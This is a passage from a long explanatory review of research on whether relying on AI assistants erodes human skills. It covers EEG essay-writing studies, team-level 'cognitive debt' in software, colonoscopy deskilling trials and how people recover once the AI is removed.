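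Being able to try things out may also help people learn. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 54 people who learned with an unrestricted model, with a tutor that couldn't give complete solutions, or with the same kind of tutor plus a workbench for running and debugging code. The workbench group improved the most, both among people who started with little knowledge and among those who started with more. We would expect this if people learn a lot by making and diagnosing errors. But the researchers were testing their own system, and no group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the workbench users learned more than they would have from an ordinary course.

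The advice to ask an assistant for explanations rests on weaker evidence. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the six successful repairers in Sankaranarayanan's and the careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' all chose their own approach, and none of these experiments randomly assigned people to ask for explanations. The advice is still sensible, since asking about a concept takes little effort and the learner still does the practice.

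The same kind of help may also affect people differently. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI for drafting. On a later task without the AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never used it. The junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. The AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Yao also cites a study in which chess players improved by about 11 rating points a year when they trained with computers, with most of the gain among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves.

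The forms of help that worked in experiments are hard to keep up at work. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 72% of the people who had to explain their code described the window as annoying or an obstacle at first, even though the study lasted only two hours. Mehra, Suri and colleagues at Accenture propose a gentler design in *Agents That Teach* (2026). Their prototype runs beside a coding agent and records why the agent made each change. When a change involves an idea the developer probably doesn't know, the system adds a question to a queue and offers a short lesson if the answer reveals a gap. The developer can open the queue at any time without interrupting the agent's work.

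Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype on users. The queue never interrupts anyone, so it is easy to ignore. Our programmer has a deadline on Friday and an agent that has already fixed the bug, and might not open the queue for weeks.

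## The essay-writing brain study and the idea of cognitive debt

Most of the learning experiments tested people soon after they had worked with AI, whereas cognitive debt is a claim about harm that appears later. The phrase became famous when Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues published *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT Media Lab preprint about the brain activity of people writing essays. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists CNN, *Nature* and *The New Yorker* among the outlets that covered it. By early 2026, software engineers were using the same phrase for a different problem, in which a team no longer understands its own code.

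### Three essays with one tool, then a swap

The 54 participants were students from the Boston area, aged 18 to 39. They wrote short essays like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. Kosmyna and colleagues split them into three groups of 18, which wrote with ChatGPT, with Google's search engine, or with no tool. Everyone came back for two more sessions and stayed in the same group.

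In the fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without help, and people from the no-tool group wrote with ChatGPT, all on topics they had already written about. The search group didn't swap, and only 18 people completed this session. The experiment took four months.

The participants wore EEG caps, whose electrodes record small changes in voltage at the scalp that arise when many brain cells are active together. Researchers divide the signal into bands by frequency. Theta waves repeat about four to eight times a second, alpha waves about eight to twelve times, and beta waves faster than that.

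Connectivity is a statistic calculated from pairs of electrodes. If the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another a moment later, the two are coupled in that direction. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded from 32 electrodes, which gives 32 × 31 = 992 ordered pairs in each frequency band.

Strong coupling suggests that different parts of the brain are working together on the task. Coupling changes from minute to minute with what a person is doing, so weak coupling during one essay doesn't mean that the brain has lost connections. It doesn't necessarily mean less thinking either. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that connectivity also varies with attention, strategy and motivation. The groups were also doing physically different things. Someone writing alone spends most of the session composing and typing, while someone using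 ChatGPT spends more of it reading, and an EEG picks up these differences.

### Connectivity, quotation and authorship

Kosmyna and colleagues found that brain connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote without tools, moderate in those who used a search engine, and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written and felt the least ownership of them, while the people without tools felt the most.

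The three groups ranked less consistently than this summary suggests. According to Stanković and colleagues, the ChatGPT group had a larger number of significant connections than the no-tool group in the beta band, and stronger connectivity than the search group in some other bands. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so their counts show how often one group exceeded the other, but not how strong the connectivity was in either.

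The other results are roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT wrote much of the text. Time reported that by the end of the study the ChatGPT users were often copying and pasting. People who paste a paragraph haven't composed its sentences, so they will struggle to recite one and are right to feel less like the author. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of learning, because it matters more whether a student understands the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers.

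The search group could quote their essays about as well as the people with no tools. Stanković and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that cognitive debt rises with the amount of work people delegate, because the search group had delegated some work. But search users still had to write their own sentences, so the result fits a narrower version of the idea, in which people may remember what they compose even if they look things up while writing.

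Peter Attia, a physician who writes about health, objects that the experiment may show only that writing the essays with ChatGPT took less thought, not that anyone became less able to think. He interprets the drop in brain activity over repeated sessions as people getting better at using the tool, while Time described the same people as getting lazier with each essay. The EEG results fit both accounts, because someone who has learned to delegate well and someone who has stopped trying would both do less mental work.

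The participants reported feeling short of time, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than they otherwise would. Students in real courses have more time and more reasons to care. Guido Makransky, an educational psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, said that real students would and should use AI differently.

### How much could be luck

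Stanković and colleagues calculate that an experiment of this design needs about 159 participants, nearly three times as many as took part. That number would give a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a stricter standard than the 80% researchers often use. By the same formula, about 100 participants would give an 80% chance, and 54 give roughly a 50% chance. In an experiment this small, statistically significant differences tend to be overestimates, because a modest effect usually reaches significance only if chance has enlarged it.

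The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on brain activity, testing all 992 pairs of electrodes in one frequency band at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 50 pairs by chance. Signals from neighbouring electrodes also tend to rise and fall together, so these false positives could form a cluster that looks like a meaningful pattern.

Researchers can correct for this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag, and Kosmyna and colleagues say they did so for multiple comparisons. But they capped the number of analyses at 1,000 without explaining how they chose which to run, and they compared their p-values only with the usual 0.05 threshold. Stanković and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how consistently Kosmyna's team had applied the correction. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust the details, such as claims about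 particular frequency bands or brain regions. The broad difference between the groups may still be real, since it would be surprising if writing an essay and supervising one produced the same brain activity.

Some of the reporting is also inconsistent. Kosmyna and colleagues state that 55 people completed the experiment but analyse 54, without explaining why they left one out. In their discussion, they say that the no-tool group was more satisfied with its essays, although its satisfaction ratings were the lowest of the three groups in the first session and stayed below the search group's after that.

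### The only session about lasting effects

The first three sessions compare people who have help with people who don't, so they can't show whether ChatGPT affects people after they stop using it. Only the fourth session provides evidence on that. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, had weaker alpha and beta connectivity, which the researchers interpret as under-engagement. The people who moved from no tool to ChatGPT remembered more of their work, and their brain activity resembled that of the search group.

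If the 18 people split evenly, each group had nine. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of nine gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d is about 1.4, a very large effect. The 18 were also only half of the 36 people in the two groups that swapped, and those who came back may have differed from those who didn't.

The larger difficulty is unequal practice. By the fourth session, the no-tool group had written three essays unaided while wearing the cap, and the ChatGPT group had written none. In an invented example, an index of connectivity in the no-tool group rises from 10 in the first session to 12 in the second and 14 in the third, as people get used to the task. A former ChatGPT user then writes alone for the first time and scores 11. She is 3 points below the no-tool group's third session but 1 point above its first, perhaps because she already knows the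 topic.

Her 3-point deficit could therefore be a mixture of two things:

deficit = practice she missed + harm done by using ChatGPT

To separate lost skill from missed practice, researchers would need a group that skipped the first three sessions and then wrote one essay alone. If its members also scored 11, three sessions with ChatGPT would have been no worse for people than skipping the sessions. Missed practice still matters to students, since essays are set to provide it, but it is a failure to gain skill rather than a loss of it. Stanković and colleagues suggest a different control, in which some people keep the same tool and return to a familiar topic, to measure the effect of familiarity by itself.

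Even the memory results from this session are uncertain, because the preprint's reports of them conflict. In one part, Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT. In the discussion they report the reverse, which matches the abstract. If the abstract is right, the people who remembered more had already written about the topic without ChatGPT, and they may have been remembering that earlier work.

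### Cautions, replies and the state of the paper

Kosmyna and her colleagues have described their study more carefully than much of the coverage has. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" when asked whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot". They describe the experiment as one of the first of its kind and expect later work with other tasks and populations to add to it. They released the paper before peer review because they thought the topic was urgent and wanted wider comment quickly.

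The evidence supports that caution better than it supports some of the preprint's wording. Kosmyna and colleagues write in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Calling weaker connectivity underperformance assumes that more connectivity is better, which the experiment didn't test. The title's "accumulation of cognitive debt" also describes a harm that builds up, which only the fourth session could have detected.

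In *When AI thinks for us, the brain gets quieter*, Brodsky's interview published by IBM, Kosmyna says she thinks that writing unaided first may have helped people in that session stay engaged once they got ChatGPT, but that her team doesn't know for sure. She also acknowledges that the sample was small and the task narrow.

The paper by Kosmyna and colleagues still seems to be a preprint. The Media Lab's page on it listed it as one in August 2026, and so did *PAUSE* (2026), a September paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use. Kosmyna and Hauptmann had warned that peer review could take up to two years, so the delay is weak evidence about the paper's quality. Later versions may have fixed some of the inconsistencies that Stanković and colleagues found.

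Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with more people. Kosmyna told Brodsky that her next study, on programmers, showed "some of the same trends", but she wouldn't share the results before peer review. The closest published comparison is Burelli and colleagues' EEG experiment with student programmers, which found only small signs of lower mental effort with ChatGPT. Larger experiments that remove people's access to AI test the lasting effect more directly than either study.

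### When a team loses track of its own code

In software, cognitive debt concerns what a team knows about one program. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, gave the best-known account in February 2026, when she said the term was already gaining traction. Willison (2026) called her essay the best explanation he had seen.

Storey starts from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued decades ago that a program is both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds, covering what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Suppose our programmer's payment page waits for the bank's confirmation before it sends a receipt. She knows that an earlier version sent receipts for payments that failed, so she would stop a colleague from removing the wait to make the page faster. If an agent wrote the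 page and nobody asked why it waits, the code could be identical, but the team wouldn't know that the wait was important.

Storey saw something like this in a course where student teams built software over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but after talking to them, Storey concluded that the main problem was that nobody could explain why the team had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

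Storey's example is a single team that also had messy code, so her diagnosis is a judgement about which problem was worse. She doesn't say how much of the code AI had written. Teams can lose their understanding of a program without AI, for example when the people who built it leave. AI could speed up this loss, because an agent can produce code much faster than people can absorb it.

If a team has time to understand 25 changes a week and agents raise the number it merges from 20 to 60, the backlog of changes it doesn't understand grows by 35 a week. A review queue would grow the same way, but the team could see the changes waiting in it. These changes have already gone to customers and the tests pass, so no list shows that the team still has to understand them.

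Storey later divided the problem into three kinds of debt, which the software writer Martin Fowler summarizes in his column *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026). Technical debt comes from decisions that make code harder to change. Cognitive debt builds up when a team's shared understanding erodes faster than the team rebuilds it. Intent debt builds up when nobody properly records the goals and limits that should guide the system. In a June 2026 post, Storey compares intent debt to missing road signs, which matter most to drivers from out of town. New employees and agents are in the same position as those drivers.

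The table compares technical debt with the two meanings of cognitive debt.

| | Technical debt | Cognitive debt in a team | Cognitive debt in a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | The code | The developers' shared understanding | One person's memory or skill |
| What people save now | Time spent on good design | Time spent understanding changes | Mental effort |
| What it may cost later | Slow, difficult changes | Changes that break things unexpectedly | Worse work without the tool |
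| How to reduce it | Restructure the code | Rebuild the understanding | Practise without the tool |

The last two columns don't depend on each other. Our programmer might be as skilled as ever and have no idea how her team's newest service works, while a beginner might know every line of a small program and be unable to write another. So even if every result of the essay experiment held up, it wouldn't be evidence for Storey's claim about teams, and the student team isn't evidence about brains.

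Most of the experiments with code don't measure cognitive debt either. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers could extend AI-assisted code as quickly as code written without AI. That is reassuring about technical debt, but those newcomers had no understanding of the program to lose. Balepur and colleagues came closer when they asked students what would happen if a line of their own program changed, and found that agent users knew less. Someone could ask a whole team similar questions every few months, although Storey says the field still has to work out how to measure cognitive debt.

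Storey suggests that teams may be in trouble when people hesitate to change anything for fear of side effects, depend on one or two colleagues who know how things work, or feel that the system is becoming a black box. Her remedies include having at least one person fully understand each AI-written change before release, recording why the team made it, and holding regular sessions to rebuild shared understanding. These all take time, and some would cancel part of the speed gained from AI. She asked readers for examples of practices that work in real teams, so in February the remedies were still mostly proposals. She thinks AI might help too, for example by summarizing what has changed, and in a later post she argues that careful use could make a team's cognitive work more visible.

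### Who repays, and whether anyone has to

Someone who takes out a loan knows how much she owes and when it is due. When our programmer merges a change she hasn't understood, she knows neither, and the payment may never come due. Suppose it would take her 20 minutes to understand the change today. If she waits until something breaks, it will take an hour, because she will have forgotten what she asked for. If there is a one in four chance that anyone will ever need to understand it, waiting costs 15 minutes on average and saves 20. If the chance is one in two, waiting costs 30 minutes and she should read the code now. In general, putting it off is worthwhile when:

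q × R < U

Here U is the time it takes to understand the change now, R is the time it takes to understand it later, and q is the chance that anybody will need to do so. The extra 40 minutes in the example works like interest. A throwaway script may create no debt because its q is close to zero. The payment page has a high q, and its R also has to include the sales lost while she reads.

If our programmer changes jobs, a colleague will spend the hour, but the 20 minutes she saved will still count towards her own output. A company that rewards merged changes therefore encourages its developers to run up debts that other people will settle. The loss of a personal skill can't be passed on in the same way. A student who lets ChatGPT write her essays loses the practice herself, though a future employer may also be worse off.

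Teams can usually clear their kind of debt by reading the code, and agents may be making this faster, since they can explain an unfamiliar file in minutes. But agents can't reliably recover a reason that nobody recorded. If the only person who knew why the payment page waits has left, the team may have to rediscover the reason by breaking something.

How a person recovers from cognitive debt depends on whether they never learned the skill or learned it and lost it. Someone who never learned to write an essay can still learn, perhaps with no more effort than it would have taken before, in which case she has only postponed the work. Someone whose skill has faded may need much less practice to recover it, like the microsurgery trainees who regained their speed with one more attempt. The essay experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the former ChatGPT users wrote only one essay unaided,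 and a second or third might have closed the gap.

Kosmyna worries most about children, because their brains are still developing. If a child doesn't learn a skill at the age when it comes most easily, later practice might not make up for it, and the loss could be permanent, which the word "debt" doesn't convey. Her youngest participants were 18, so her experiment can't show whether this happens.

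## What happens when the AI is taken away, and how long the loss lasts

Whether people recover after giving up AI depends on why they do worse without it. If they are still adjusting to working without it, the effect may wear off in an afternoon. If they are putting in less effort, a bonus might help, and if a skill has faded, they need practice. A single test right after the AI is taken away can't distinguish these causes, so researchers have to wait before testing people or test them more than once, and few have done either.

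### In the first minutes

Liu and her colleagues ran three randomized experiments that tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, some people with a chat assistant and others without, and then everyone tried three more alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others.

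The AI group had just lost a tool, though, while nothing had changed for the comparison group. The next experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving the comparison group a panel of worked examples that also disappeared before the test. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the comparison group 77% (d = −0.20), and the groups did not differ significantly overall in how often they gave up. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers. They also did worse than they had on a short pretest at the start of the experiment.

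That drop from the pretest doesn't mean they had become worse at fractions. The pretest problems took one step each, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three final problems took several. One of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had come up earlier in the session. People without AI had already tried it, but anyone who had copied the answer was working it out for the first time. Some of the gap between the groups therefore probably comes from missed practice.

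The last experiment tested reading comprehension. People answered five questions about short texts, with or without GPT-5, and then everyone answered three more without it. After exclusions, the 85 people in the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the 83 people in the comparison group (d = −0.42, interval −0.73 to −0.11). Slightly more people had dropped out of the AI group's results, so the researchers also removed its two weakest members to even up the numbers, and the gap remained at 78% against 89%.

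The AI group skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the comparison group. If skipped questions count as unsolved, skipping accounts for about 7 points of the 13-point gap between the groups. The session took about 13 minutes, and adults don't lose the ability to follow an argument in that time, so lower effort is the most likely explanation for most of the loss. The researchers had told everyone that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, which gave people little reason to persist.

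Liu and her colleagues suggest that people find work more tiring to do themselves after seeing AI finish it in seconds. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can manage alone. Either effect could wear off quickly or grow each time someone uses AI. The October 2026 version of the paper reports no later test, and the researchers say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

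The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied how tempting it was to ask for help. Its 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. The researchers randomly assigned people to no help, help with a deduction of 0.1 points per request, or help with a deduction of 0.18 points. A solved puzzle earned one point, and five requests were enough to get the full answer because only one place remained for the sixth object. Someone who did this kept 0.5 points with the smaller deduction and 0.1 points with the larger one.

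People made an average of 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. Between the two unaided phases, correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 for people who had no help, 1.66 for those who had expensive help and 1.32 for those who had cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because even the largest difference passes only a lenient statistical test. All three groups improved, so cheap help may have slowed learning but did not destroy a skill. In the last phase, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had had no help.

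The researchers then checked whether people's speed in the middle phase predicted how fast they later worked alone. For those who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correct placements a minute, about 6% of their actual speed. For those who hadn't, it was too low by 0.15, probably because they were still improving. A manager who judged workers by their output with the tool available would therefore overrate those who asked for help and underrate those who didn't.

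How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement, but how often they asked did not. The link between working time and improvement was small and barely distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask. The helper was a simple program that was always right.

### One to six weeks later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more in a single study session when they had access to an AI assistant. Students without AI improved their test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later, which is long enough for annoyance at losing a tool to pass. The students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so they seem not to have noticed the extra learning.

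According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. The students chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, which could have inflated the immediate gain.

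*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after a longer delay and found a loss. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to rely on books, papers, course notes and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later he gave them a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5% (d = 0.68, interval 0.24 to 1.12).

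Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, and draws two curves that start at 100% and then separate. But nobody took a test at the beginning, so the shared starting point is an assumption. If the ChatGPT users knew 70% of the answers when they gave their presentations and the others knew 81%, both groups lost 12.5 points by the day of the test. If both groups knew 81%, the ChatGPT users lost 23.5 points. We can't tell from the experiment whether the ChatGPT users learned less or forgot faster.

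The ChatGPT users estimated that they had studied for 3.2 hours, and the other students estimated 5.8. When Barcaui compared students who had studied for the same length of time, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5, so studying less could account for about two fifths of the loss. The remaining gap suggests that students learned less from an hour with ChatGPT than from an hour with a textbook, but these figures are imprecise because students estimated their own hours.

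Of the 120 students, 35 didn't take the final test. Each group lost about the same number, but the students who left may still have differed from the rest. Nobody checked whether the textbook group had avoided AI, and if some of them had used it, the true gap is probably larger. The students were learning something new, so the result is evidence of a skill that never fully formed rather than one that faded.

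Chess training has produced a similar lasting gap. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes students who fell behind other trainees when they could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted during practice. The gap remained in tests several weeks after training ended, which is hard to explain as a passing reaction to losing the AI. In interviews, students said they knew that too much help would hurt their learning, but they still asked for it in difficult positions.

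### Months: colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, is the best-known evidence that experienced professionals do worse after using AI. Its 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The study used a trial already running at four centres. From late 2021, a system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen switched on or off automatically, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

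The doctors had AI on some days and not on others, so the drop in detection from 28.4% to 22.4% reflects how they did on the days without it. It doesn't show how they would have done a month after the system was removed. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who come to rely on the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. This kind of attention problem might disappear soon after a hospital removed the AI, even though the paper's title calls it "deskilling".

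Another possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, partway through the second period. The centres could then see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. These patients may have been less likely to have precancerous growths. They were slightly younger than the earlier patients, and growths are much more common after 60. But more of them were men, who have more growths. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for factors that weren't recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come in.

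The results on AI days add to this doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate on AI days should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. Something seems to have lowered detection on days with and without AI. The new patients may explain the drop, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully all the time.

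Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The detection rate fell by 12 points at the centre where it had been highest, 39.7%, and by less at the two centres where it had been lowest. If the first centre's rate was unusually high that autumn by chance, it would have tended to fall anyway. The number of advanced growths (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy stayed the same, but these were rare enough that a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

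A fairer test would remove the AI completely, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found such a polyp.

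| | Poland | Norway, all doctors | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 31.5% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, on days between AI days | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| Without AI, after its removal | – | 30.0% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before it. Detection rates fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if doctors pay less attention while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups.

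Other differences might explain the contrast. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. There were also few of them. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for their change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and by the final phase an average of nearly two years had passed since they joined the study, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

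The Norwegian study also gives one average for the whole period after the AI was taken away. If the doctors did badly for two weeks and then returned to normal, that average could be close to what it would have been without the dip. The study is good evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it can't show how long a small loss would take to disappear.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is mostly reassuring but not very strong. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, though they warn that ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But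 they looked back at the records of only six doctors, too few to rule out that the groups differed to begin with. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

### Years: accountants and pilots

Language-model assistants have been in wide use for only four years, so most evidence on longer periods comes from older kinds of automation. Fan describes one exception, a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered fell, while their scores on unsupervised tests rose. We would expect this if many students let AI do their practice, but AI use was not randomly assigned, and other things also changed for students in those years.

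Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, 2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software handled the routine bookkeeping, including depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants found that they could no longer do this work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill earlier, because the software kept producing the accounts. Macnamara and colleagues predict that people who use AI assistants will also fail to notice their skills declining.

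This is the clearest case of a workplace discovering that it had lost a skill when its software was taken away. However, it involves only one firm, and the researchers relied mainly on interviews rather than before-and-after tests. Some accountants may never have learned the procedure, since a firm with working software has little reason to teach it. The software also followed fixed rules, so its users had less to check than chatbot users do.

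There are more direct measurements from aviation, where pilots have used autopilots and computerized navigation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots said they rarely practised flying by hand, but they could still read the instruments and control the plane fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental side of the job, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument.

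Nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation, so we can't tell how much skill they had lost. The pattern still matters for AI assistants, which take over thinking more than movement. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their mental skills better when they actively follow the flight while the computer flies. Unlike the accountants, pilots also return to the simulator regularly for training and checks, which may be one reason they kept as much skill as they did.

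### Customer-service agents who kept their gains

People can still perform better than they did before they had AI when it is taken away. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents with access to it resolved about 15% more problems per hour. When the system went down, agents who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. These gains were larger for agents who had used it for longer, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

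When the assistant failed, agents still worked faster than they had before they started using it. The outages were accidents, so agents couldn't have picked easy chats for them. They had apparently learned from the assistant's suggestions, for example how to diagnose a common fault or calm an annoyed customer.

The nature of the work may explain why the result differs from those for fractions and essays. A support agent reads a suggestion, decides whether it fits, and finds out from the customer whether it worked. She does this many times a day and the same problems keep coming back, so each suggestion is a worked example she can reuse. A doctor looking for polyps learns much less from a box on the screen, which points out a growth she might have found herself but doesn't teach her how to search the rest of the bowel.

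The least experienced agents gained most from the assistant, and they also had the most to learn. People who already know the job well may have little to learn from it and more skill to lose. Handling a chat quickly is also a narrower skill than diagnosing an unfamiliar problem. The agents always expected the assistant to come back, so their speed during an outage is weak evidence of how they would do after six months without it.

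Yan and colleagues' distinction between performance and learning also applies in the other direction. People can learn as a side effect of working with AI when its output shows them how to do something and they use it repeatedly. Students who ask for explanations may benefit in the same way. Agents that complete whole jobs in the background offer fewer chances to learn, because the person may never see the intermediate steps.

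### How to find out whether people recover

No published study appears to have followed people who stopped using a language-model assistant and tested them repeatedly to see whether their unaided performance recovered. Liu's experiments end within minutes. Barcaui tested people once, and the essay study had ChatGPT users write alone in only one session, its fourth. The chess follow-up came weeks later, but it measured whether a difference in learning lasted, not whether a lost skill returned. The Norwegian colonoscopy study comes closest, but it used a detection system rather than a language model and pooled all the results from after the system was removed. Fan proposes following students across courses or semesters to learn whether effects fade, persist or grow.

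In a good recovery study, researchers would test everybody without AI, then randomly assign them to several months of work with or without it. They would then remove the AI and test everyone on the first day without it, and again after a week, a month and three months. The initial test gives K₀ and would show whether somebody had the skill to begin with. The later tests would show whether any gap closes.

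Knowing when people recover would help explain why they do, especially if the researchers paid some people extra for correct work. The table gives invented figures for the gaps in test points between people who used AI and people who didn't.

| Test without AI | Passing adjustment | Less effort | Faded skill | Skill never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First day, with pay for correct work | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
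| After a week of working without AI | 0 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| After three months of working without AI | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Most experiments include only a first-day test without extra pay, which would give the same 10 points in every case. Real people will probably show a mixture of these patterns. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, so they should recover a faded skill sooner than they could learn one they never had.

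The study would also need a group that did neither the work nor any practice, to separate harm done by the AI, such as bad habits, from the effect of missed practice. The essay experiment had no such group. An employer might accept a loss from missed practice as readily as she accepts that someone who changes jobs gets rusty at the old one.

Each test is also practice. If everyone takes four tests, they may recover because of the tests rather than because of the passing time. The researchers could deal with this by testing a different random part of each group on each date, but then they would need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, a simple comparison needs about:

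n = 16 / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group. A difference as large as Barcaui's, 0.68, requires about 35 people per group. Liu's fraction experiment with the smaller effect, 0.20, requires about 400, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. Fan recommends planning for effects between 0.1 and 0.2, with samples in the thousands, because students cluster in courses, some drop out, and others secretly use AI. Barcaui lost 29% of his students in 45 days, and a study over several months could lose more. If the people who struggle most without AI are the ones who quit, the group will seem to recover even if nobody's skill improves.

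Hospitals may be the easiest place to measure how long the loss lasts, because they already record how often each doctor finds a growth, and an AI system that can be switched on and off by date makes random assignment simple. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which, for example, some centres would start with AI and others without it, then swap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period they compare. The four Polish centres did 648 in three months on the days without AI, so tracking recovery month by month would take many more centres.

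Skill loss is hard to study in programmers because few will agree to give up AI for several months, as METR found when developers withheld tasks from its second experiment. Accidental interruptions are informative only if people have no other AI to use. Most of the developers Hua studied switched to another model when they lost Fable 5, so their work in those weeks doesn't show how well they could program alone. An employer could learn more from a planned week without AI, in which a programmer fixes a few ordinary bugs on Monday and a few more on Friday.
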